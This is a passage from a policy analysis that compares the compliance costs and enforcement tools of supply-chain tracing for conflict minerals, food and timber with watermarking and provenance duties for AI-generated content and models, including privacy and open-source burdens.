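Costs seem to have fallen since then. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) estimates 481 hours per filing, including 360 hours of work by the company's own staff. Those 360 hours are less than a tenth of the staff time in the 2014 survey, but the survey figure included setting up the programmes. At the survey's average of $70 an hour, the in-house work of all 1,009 filers would cost about $25 million a year. The SEC says its estimate is not based on a representative survey, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

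### How questionnaires multiply

NAM assumed that a company would spend two and a half hours on each supplier, two to change the contract and half an hour to check the answers. At $50 an hour, that is $125 per supplier. The industry's total cost depends on how many suppliers each company has and how often companies ask the same suppliers.

Suppose 1,000 manufacturers each buy from 50 component makers, each component maker buys from 10 metal traders, and each trader buys from 4 smelters. If every firm forwards every questionnaire separately, one manufacturer's inquiry leads to 50 requests to component makers, 500 to traders and 2,000 to smelters. Together, the 1,000 manufacturers generate 2.55 million requests.

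But there are far fewer firms than requests. Suppose the industry has 5,000 component makers, 1,000 traders and 300 smelters. On average, a component maker would then receive 10 requests, a trader 500 and a smelter almost 6,700. The firms furthest from the consumer answer the most requests, although the law may not apply to them.

| Arrangement | Work for the whole industry |
|---|---|
| Firms forward every questionnaire separately | 2,550,000 requests |
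| The same, but auditors check the smelters and publish a list | 550,000 requests and 300 audits |
| Each firm asks each supplier once and reuses the answer | 104,000 requests |
| Every firm enters its suppliers once in a shared registry | 7,300 entries |

An audit costs far more than a questionnaire. But if a smelter needs half an hour to answer each request, at $50 an hour, 2 million requests would cost $50 million, while 300 audits at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. If traders reused their smelters' answers, the smelters would receive only 4,000 requests, which would cost $100,000 to answer. The audits would then cost more, and the reason to pay for them would be that somebody checks the answers.

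A component maker can send the same list of smelters to all its customers only if the list covers its whole business, so a customer who wants to know which smelters supplied a particular part needs a separate answer. Company-wide replies frustrate phone makers, but reusing them keeps the system affordable.

The SEC's upper estimate counted 1,060 suppliers for each of 5,994 companies, or 6.35 million in all, while its lower estimate used 278,000. Schwartz and Nelson calculate that the two figures agree only if about 96% of the 6.35 million are repeat counts of the same firms. In the example, 1,000 manufacturers have 50 component makers each, which gives 50,000 supplier relationships, but there are only 5,000 suppliers, so 90% are repeat counts. Schwartz and Nelson think an overlap of 96% is too high for real industries, and they may be right, but a forecast that ignores overlap can still be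 wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### The food traceability rule

The FDA's *Requirement for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) estimates that the rule on lot codes costs $570 million a year, averaged over 20 years with future costs discounted by 7% a year. That estimate has a range of $63 million to $2.3 billion. With a 3% discount rate, the estimate is $551 million a year.

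Congress required the rule's public health benefits to outweigh the cost of compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule*. *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, the FDA's analysis of its proposal to delay the rule by two and a half years, estimates that the delay would save companies $73 million a year but cost the public $112 million a year in lost benefits, at a 7% discount rate. Over 20 years, the net loss has a present value of about $410 million.

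The FDA's central estimates therefore imply that its proposed delay would lose more in benefits than it saves. The ranges overlap almost completely, at $5 million to $308 million for the savings and $8 million to $322 million for the lost benefits, so the savings could also be larger. The FDA pointed out that companies depend on their trading partners' data and that the rule achieves its full health benefits only if everyone complies. A distributor that prepares early pays for its new system immediately but can make only limited use of it until its suppliers start sending lot codes.

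### The Commission's 75% saving

The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) estimates that changes to the deforestation regulation have cut its annual cost to companies by about 75%, from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. The Commission calculated both figures by multiplying the number of companies by an assumed cost for each, rather than measuring them, since the main duties had not yet begun.

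The baseline is also broader than the one in the Commission's original impact assessment, which assumed that only half of importers would have extra costs and left out later companies in the chain and producers within the EU. The new baseline includes all of them. The 75% saving is therefore measured against a new estimate of what the 2023 rules would have cost, not the forecast lawmakers had when they passed them.

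The Commission assumes a cost of €10,000 a year for an importer buying from countries with standard or high deforestation risk, the middle of three values in the original assessment (the others were €1,000 and €15,000). For importers buying from low-risk countries, the Commission assumes half of the €10,000, and for small farmers and foresters, €500. The estimate leaves out one-off costs, such as buying computer systems and training staff.

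A rough calculation from the Commission's inputs suggests that importers save less than everyone else. Before the changes, there are 352,000 importers, a fifth of them buying from low-risk countries, and their costs total about €3.2 billion. After the changes, there are 275,000 importers, just over half of them buying from low-risk countries, and each also saves on paperwork and exempt products. Their total falls to about €1.7 billion. Everyone else's costs fall from roughly €4.9 billion to €0.3 billion, or by about 94%.

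Most of that second reduction is also an assumption. The Commission expects small producers in low-risk countries to update their single declaration once every 20 years, so it lowers its estimate of their annual cost by 95%, from €500 to €25. It applies the same percentage to companies further down the chain because they no longer pass on reference numbers, and then lowers its estimate of their costs a little more.

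The largest savings come from the simpler regime for small producers and from changes to the list of products. Large companies further down the chain each save a lot, but they are relatively few, so they contribute less to the total. Lawmakers could therefore have kept these companies' duty to pass on the reference number and still achieved much of the saving.

The Commission values the regulation's environmental benefits at €7 billion a year, well above the remaining cost of €2.0 billion. But it assumes that the regulation prevents all the deforestation attributed to the products covered. If the regulation prevented only 29% of that deforestation, the benefits would barely match the cost. The Commission also leaves out forest degradation, so it probably underestimates the benefits for wood.

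### Small firms and producers

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at small firms. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 0.38% of it on tracing conflict minerals if its costs matched the 2014 survey's average for small companies. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.011%, even if its costs were three times as high. The FDA raised a similar concern about food in its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* of the proposed traceability rule, warning that some small firms might face annual costs of more than 1% of their revenue.

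Exempting small firms from a law doesn't always protect them. Testifying to Congress for the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), Vargo (2012) predicted that large customers would pass the conflict minerals questions on to tens of thousands of small and medium-sized companies that don't report to the SEC. NAM was lobbying for a lighter rule, but almost every company that later filed reported surveying its suppliers, which supports the prediction. A small supplier can rarely refuse a customer that buys half its output, and it may not be able to raise its prices to cover the cost of the work.

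Producers can lose even more if buyers leave the region. Suppose a manufacturer saves $30,000 a year by using Congolese tin, but tracing it costs $50,000. The manufacturer will buy elsewhere, even if the mine has no connection with an armed group. The manufacturer's compliance cost then falls, so a survey of manufacturers would record a saving, even though the miners lose their income. The SEC recognised that the rule might raise the price of minerals from outside the Congo, as would happen if buyers switched, but did not estimate the increase.

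Apple's instruction to stop buying from the DRC and Rwanda affects an honest mine the same way whatever Apple's reasons. But neither that instruction nor the House committee leaders' complaint about American firms leaving shows how much income miners have lost because of the rule. War, smuggling, taxes and metal prices also affect where companies buy, and a fair estimate would have to separate their effects from the rule's.

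### How cost limits the EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act makes its quality requirements for marks depend on implementation costs as well as technical feasibility. A provider can therefore argue that a more durable watermark exists but is too expensive. Neither the article nor the EU code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, sets a cost threshold. The code adds that limits on computing time and resources may restrict what signatories can do.

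The same technical improvement can cost providers very different amounts. If a better watermark added a tenth of a cent per picture, it would cost $10 million for ten billion pictures, about the number Google had marked by 2025, but only $1,000 for a million. An expensive testing programme would instead be harder on the small provider, which would have to spread the cost over far fewer pictures.

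The code lets smaller companies keep simpler compliance records and train their staff less extensively. Any signatory that builds on another company's model can also avoid most of the development cost by relying on that company's watermark, detector and test results.

Detectors must be free to use. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run and a single user sends unusually many requests, but regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must still have free, unlimited access. A small provider whose pictures become popular with forgers could therefore face large bills for other people's checks.

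Some costs also continue after a provider stops using a watermark. Any replacement detector must still recognise content the provider marked earlier, so a provider that changes its watermark every two years may have to support five versions after a decade.

The code makes fingerprinting and logging optional, partly because of their cost. Storage alone need not be expensive. If a fingerprint is 32 bytes, ten billion of them need 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It is harder to run a service that searches them quickly, limits wrong matches, protects users' privacy and deletes records on time. But according to the code, fingerprints or logs may reduce the cost of detection.

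The code sets no standard prices for signing, watermarking, detection or storage, and it has no provision for signatories to publish what they spend. An authority testing a provider's claim that a measure costs too much may therefore have to start from the provider's own figures. The SEC's experience is a warning, since it built much of its upper estimate on numbers from a lobby that opposed the rule's burden.

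### Cost per file and cost per company

Software can copy a signed record from one file to the next without anyone sending a questionnaire. For digital content, this could remove much of the cost per supplier and most of the cost per item. This is an advantage over tracing minerals, where staff time and outside help made up 80% of what companies spent in the 2014 survey and computer systems about a fifth.

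However, somebody first has to change the software. If it costs €200,000 to make a publishing system preserve and re-sign content credentials, a platform with a billion uploads a year would pay 0.02 cents per upload in the first year, while a local news site with 1,000 pictures would pay €200 per picture. If the company that makes the publishing software does the work once for 10,000 news sites, the cost falls to €20 per site. A full-chain duty could therefore be affordable for small publishers, but only if their software suppliers make the change for them.

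The work of checking marks is harder to reduce. If each of the code's 103 signatories on marking ran its own detector, a platform checking a million uploads against all of them would need 103 million queries. This is the same problem as with the questionnaires, and the signpost the code offers as one solution works like a registry. If 30% of the uploads carried a signpost pointing to the right detector, the platform could read a million files for signposts and send only 300,000 queries. But it would miss files that had lost their signpost unless it tried the other detectors too.

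People also have to deal with the mistakes that automated checks make. If a check costs a hundredth of a cent and a human review costs $1, a platform that scans a million unmarked pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1% pays $100 for the checks and $1,000 to review the false alarms. Complaints from photographers, legal advice and compensation would add to the cost, and cheaper computing would do little to reduce any of these expenses.

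In the model pipeline, the difference in effort between keeping a record and reconstructing it is even greater. When a developer collects training data, it can note in a few lines which model produced the data. Without that note, an investigator may need a statistical test like the one with 999 decoy keys, and the test may still fail. Leaving out the record saves the developer almost no work, and the investigator has to do the testing.

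A duty to keep existing marks is therefore much cheaper for AI content than for minerals or food, because the cost per file is low. That low cost doesn't make it much cheaper to verify marks at every hand-over, where integration, human review and liability are likely to cost more than the files themselves. A lawmaker could reasonably require every large platform and publishing-software company to preserve marks, but require only firms that can spread the cost over many files to investigate them.

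## Which features of goods schemes have an AI equivalent

Inspectors of minerals, food and timber rely on five main tools: audits at choke points, comparisons of quantities, laboratory tests, lot codes and the power to seize goods. Each has an AI counterpart, though lot codes carry over best and seizure worst.

### The case for and against the comparison

Several researchers already describe AI development as a supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents it as a graph in which arrows connect datasets, models and the companies behind them. The paper argues that companies no longer build most AI systems entirely in-house, and that spreading the work across many firms makes it unclear who is responsible for quality and liable for harm.

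*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps about 9,700 organisations and the business relationships between them. The researchers started with 36 large model developers and used software to search for news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map could help lawmakers find choke points, but its coverage is densest around the 36 starting companies and it omits private deals. It would probably include the chatbot's provider in our model pipeline but could easily miss the data firm.

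The main argument against the comparison is that AI development is a network with loops. Cocoa doesn't flow back to the farm, but the first provider might later train on text generated by the second developer's model, making each company the other's supplier. Cen and colleagues point out that "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning in such a loop, which makes it hard to apply a first-operator rule to models. The rule works better for a single picture, which has one moment of generation.

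### Audited smelters and large AI companies

Tin ore has to go through a smelter before it can be used in a phone, but a forger can avoid large AI companies by running downloaded weights at home. Suppose large providers make 95% of all AI pictures but only 30% of the deceptive ones. Auditing every large provider would then miss 70% of the deceptive pictures.

Large platforms are closer to smelters, since a forger who wants an audience can hardly avoid them. Smelting destroys the evidence of an ore's origin, whereas a platform that recompresses a picture can still attach a new signed record.

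However, an auditor needs a standard. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted benchmarks for marking exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. For platforms, auditors could begin with upload tests, which need no access to the company's systems.

The OECD's *Conclusion and policy recommendations* on minerals proposes a list of recognised smelters and, in the most worrying cases, more detailed disclosure to regulators. C2PA already has a similar list, its trust list, for signing software and cameras. In the AI equivalent of the disclosure, platforms would tell a regulator how many marked files they received and how many they served with the mark intact. The regulator could then see failures that a platform would not want to publish.

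### Comparing quantities

A sawmill that sells more certified planks than its logs could yield has to explain the difference. The same check doesn't work on a provider's records of generated pictures, because people copy pictures. If a provider has generated one million pictures and platforms find 50 million files with its watermark, the extra files may just be copies.

The log can still expose forged identities. A watermark ID that the provider never issued is false, and if two unrelated pictures have the same ID, at least one has a copied mark. Both checks need a readable ID in the mark, which the EU minimum doesn't require.

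In the model pipeline, account records can show how many answers a data firm collected, if the provider has found all the firm's accounts, but not how many developers bought the answers or how often each one trained on them. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to a tonne of cocoa, because a training run uses it up. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. If data centre records show twice as many, the developer may not have declared all its training. An auditor could detect that omission but couldn't tell whose text the developer had used.

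### Natural traces and added signals

A birch tree absorbs the isotopes of the place where it grows, whether or not its owner wants it traced, but a picture has a watermark only if someone added one. Failing to find a watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a picture is real, whereas a good DNA test that finds no horse is evidence that the meat is beef.

A positive result from a watermark detector can be more informative than an isotope test, because a watermark can identify the provider and even the individual file, while isotope ratios can only be consistent or inconsistent with a region. But a watermark is also easier to fake. A forger may be able to add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph, whereas a trader can't give Russian birch the isotope ratios of birch from a Polish forest.

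Independent laboratories can collect and test their own wood samples, but when a watermark uses a secret key, the provider holds that key and outsiders depend on the detector it offers.

The closest AI equivalent of an isotope test is a search for traces that nobody added deliberately, as in Nikolić and colleagues' comparison of models. Garina reports that, according to the EU code, such forensic detection is not yet reliable enough for pictures and text. Generators change with each new version, so their reference samples probably go out of date much faster than a forest's.

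### Lot codes and ingredient records

A salad factory that links the code on its bags to the codes of three lettuce batches does much the same as an image editor that lists three pictures as ingredients of a collage. Files have an advantage because the new file can contain the earlier records, so an investigator doesn't have to request them as they would from the factory.

Industry also draws this comparison. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of mostly large companies including IBM and Walmart, has developed standard labels for the origin, history and legal rights of data. According to OODA Loop, its members expect the labels to work like basic food safety standards.

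For models, the equivalent is a bill of materials. An early proposal, *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021), argued that models need one because they become harder to examine as the distance between developer and user grows. The version in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists a model's architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, dependencies and later modifications. With such a list, the buyer of the customer service chatbot could trace it to the second developer's model and from there to the first provider's answers.

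These records are harder to check than those for ordinary software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that building a program from its source code is deterministic, so anyone with the declared inputs can repeat the build and compare the results. Training a large model is too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, and a second run would rarely produce identical weights.

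Recalling AI models is also harder than recalling goods. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford confirmed over 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They recommended that developers withdraw the models trained on it where feasible, but that requires a list of them. A food company can also throw away one batch and keep the rest, whereas training blends the whole dataset into the same weights. There are methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't guarantee how the model's output will change.

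*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes filling the gap with signed statements about a model's ancestry that reveal selected facts without exposing trade secrets. A shared protocol would set what each company must disclose, in how much detail, and to whom. This could ease the kind of concern smelters raise about naming their sources. For example, the second developer could sign a statement that it used the first provider's answers, without disclosing the rest of its data.

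Someone would still have to check these statements, however. Shen and colleagues cite US nutrition labels, which AI policymakers often use as a model, as a warning. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking a training-data summary is harder than measuring vitamins, because querying a model can't reveal, for instance, whether the people in the data had consented.

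### Seizure and removal

Customs officers can keep illegal planks off the market by holding the container, but taking down a picture or a model doesn't remove the copies people already have. Readers still have their screenshots of the flooded railway station after a platform deletes the picture, and everyone who downloaded a model still has the weights after a repository removes it.

Trade laws written for goods may also not cover AI. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, a review of supply chain laws from around the world, Johnston (2025) finds that the main US import bans on products of forced labour refer to "goods", "wares" and "merchandise", which suggests that they apply to physical objects. According to I-CONnect's *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical standards excludes services, and so probably AI systems.

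A regulator can do more when only one company holds the weights. IAPP's *Leading corporations' proposed data provenance standards* describes the complete deletion of a model as a "sledgehammer" that regulators can use against developers who break data protection law. Deletion would work on a chatbot whose provider has never released the weights, but not on the second developer's published model.

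Removal can still reduce harm by slowing the spread. If 100,000 people would eventually have seen the station picture on a platform, and the platform deletes it after the first 10,000, the deletion prevents 90% of the views there. The platform can also use a fingerprint of the picture to help block new uploads of it.

### Five designs on the two pipelines

Proposals for AI combine these tools in different ways. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) divides duties for open-weight models among three groups, while the other proposals apply more widely.

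| Design | Who must cooperate | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation by every intermediary | Editors, publishers and platforms | Ends the attached record for all later copies, though a watermark may survive |
| Duties at choke points | Large providers, platforms and model hosts | Gives people who want to avoid marks somewhere to go |
| Shared registry | Providers, the registry's operator and whoever checks the content | A provider's refusal leaves out its own content; the operator's closure stops every search |
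| Contract terms | Each company that passes on the system or its output | Frees everyone further along from the terms |
| WITNESS's division of duties | Base-model releasers, fine-tuners and hosts | A releaser's refusal affects all descendants, a fine-tuner's one branch, and a host's the models it offers |

**Preservation by every intermediary.** If the designer's editor, the news site and the first platform all kept the station picture's content credentials, the reader would receive a complete record, but the screenshot would lose it. To prevent this, the duty would have to extend to phone software, which could copy a signed picture's record into the screenshot.

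Enforcement is fairly easy at the platforms, since an auditor can upload a file, download it again and check whether the provenance data is still there. The California Assembly bill *AB 2713* (2026), as amended in April, would forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping system provenance data from files that users download. It would also let platforms offer the provenance data as a separate download, which users could easily leave behind when reposting the file.

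For text, the data firm could add a column to its dataset for the source of each answer. This would cost little, but a firm that had broken the provider's terms would be recording evidence against itself. Shen and colleagues see the same problem in California's training-data law. Honest disclosure can expose a developer to a copyright or privacy lawsuit, while staying silent risks a civil penalty of at most $2,500 per violation.

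**Duties at choke points.** If a large provider's model generated the station picture with a durable watermark, the second platform could recognise the screenshot and label it, whatever the designer and the news site did. If somebody made the picture at home with a model that adds no watermark, the platform could rely only on its own forensic detection or the user's honesty.

California's law therefore covers model hosts, including free ones (Mayer Brown, 2025). It still covers a developer who leaves a large repository and offers the weights on a personal website, but regulators would find it much harder to monitor thousands of such sites. The duty does not cover a second developer who never releases the weights and sells access through an API, although that developer may have marking duties as a provider.

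**A shared registry** would let the second platform use the screenshot's watermark or fingerprint to look up the original record. If the provider registers 80% of its pictures, a search finds 90% of registered pictures from a screenshot, and the platform runs the search 95% of the time, the platform recovers the record in 68% of cases. The designer and the news site don't have to cooperate, as long as their edits leave the picture recognisable.

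The registry is much less suitable for chatbot answers. Many users receive the same short answer, so a match proves little, and a search can miss a longer answer that has been paraphrased. A full registry of text would also have to keep some trace of private conversations.

**Contract terms.** The provider can prohibit the designer from removing marks, and the designer can prohibit the news site from doing so. The reader who takes the screenshot has no contract with either. In the model pipeline, the provider's terms bind the data firm if it opened accounts, but usually not if it copied answers that users had posted on public websites.

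Contracts work best where the provider can cut off access, as with California's rule on revoking licences. Mondaq's *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended* notes that the state also expects providers to monitor their licensees. For downloadable weights, licence evidence from Hugging Face suggests that developers often drop restrictive terms within a step or two.

Customers can also put pressure on suppliers. Johnston argues that Germany's supply chain law may affect OpenAI through the insurer Allianz, which uses a version of ChatGPT in its daily work, although OpenAI was too small in Germany for the law to apply directly. A large buyer of the customer service chatbot could similarly refuse to sign a contract without a record of what its model was built from.

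Someone also has to act when a company breaks the terms. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examined policy documents on copyright, a related subject, and found that the documents spread duties along the chain but don't consistently state what happens when a company fails to perform them. None of the enforcement mechanisms it found applied to deployers.

Under WITNESS's division of duties, the second developer in the model pipeline would add the mark, the chatbot's seller would keep it and the repository would check for it. This fits the principle in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that responsibility should depend on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For example, only the original developer controls the original training, and only the fine-tuner knows exactly what it changed.

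The mark is the design's weak point. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning erased a watermark that a model had learned, so the chatbot's seller could remove it without refusing anything. The repository could reject the unmarked model, but it could hardly add a new mark to the weights without retraining the model. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy at home never has to return to the repository. The design would therefore mostly catch careless developers and make evasion somewhat harder for the rest.

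### Privacy and the exposure of creators

A duty to preserve everything in content credentials could endanger people, because the credentials can reveal a creator's identity and location. The World Privacy Forum found that C2PA's rules let creators redact only some types of this data. It also found that C2PA itself warns, in its analysis of possible harms, that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that states might abuse the system. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025) raises particular concerns about field journalists, who may face physical danger if a file reveals who or where they are.

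One reply is to limit the duty to information about tools, as California does and WITNESS proposed for the EU. The *California AI Transparency Act* protects only data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. WITNESS would also let companies remove personal details if the person concerned asked, or if the record didn't need them.

This answers most of the objection for AI-generated content, because disclosing that an AI system made a picture requires no personal data. But the provider's log may still link a unique ID to a user's account, even if the ID means nothing to the public. The law would also need to limit who can see that log and how long the provider keeps it.

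Photographers need a different solution, since their records are meant to show that a real person or camera took the picture. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes options ranging from signing under a pseudonym to full anonymity. Greater anonymity will probably make it harder to judge the source, or to withdraw trust from one dishonest signer without affecting everyone in the same group.

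### The burden on open-source developers

A volunteer who publishes a small model has no compliance staff and may not know how to build a watermark that survives fine-tuning. Rules that only large firms can afford to follow would also protect those firms from competition, a risk that Johnston sees in supply chain duties generally. WITNESS would keep the duty and address the technical objections in implementation guidance.

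Hosts could take over some of the work by offering free marking tools and automatic tests. Disputes over the results could cost far more than the tests. If a repository tested two million models at a cent each, it would pay $20,000. If the tests wrongly flagged 1% of the models, and each of these led to an appeal that took an hour of staff time at $50, the appeals would cost $1 million. To save this money, a host might delete flagged models without hearing appeals, and volunteers would lose models that were wrongly flagged.

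The benefit also depends on where the mark is placed. If separate code adds it, anyone who downloads the model can delete that code, so the test would burden honest developers and barely slow a forger. A lawmaker could start by requiring developers to declare the parent model and training data, which a volunteer can do in a few lines. Marks in the weights could become mandatory only once they survive ordinary fine-tuning.

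### False trust and unfair suspicion

Paquin expects that platforms may one day flag or prioritise content with a verified origin, much as trust on the web shifted from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS. But a valid signature doesn't make a photograph's caption true, just as HTTPS protects data on its way to a website without making the website trustworthy.

WITNESS warns that inconsistent labelling creates a "systematic bias in favor of labeled content". One option it offers is a neutral icon that opens the underlying record without declaring the content real or artificial. Platforms could introduce this icon immediately, but many viewers would probably never open the record, and those who did would have to interpret it themselves. The alternative is a clear label such as "AI-generated" or "AI-manipulated", which is easier to understand but requires companies to agree on the boundaries between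 categories.

Honest people without a mark face the opposite problem, because missing C2PA data can itself lower trust in a file, as the World Privacy Forum notes. If platforms also ranked unsigned pictures lower, photographers who removed a record for safety or used an old camera would lose part of their audience. Signed photographs are still so rare on news sites that a missing record is almost no evidence of anything. Until that changes, platforms could show valid records to viewers who want them without penalising pictures that have none.
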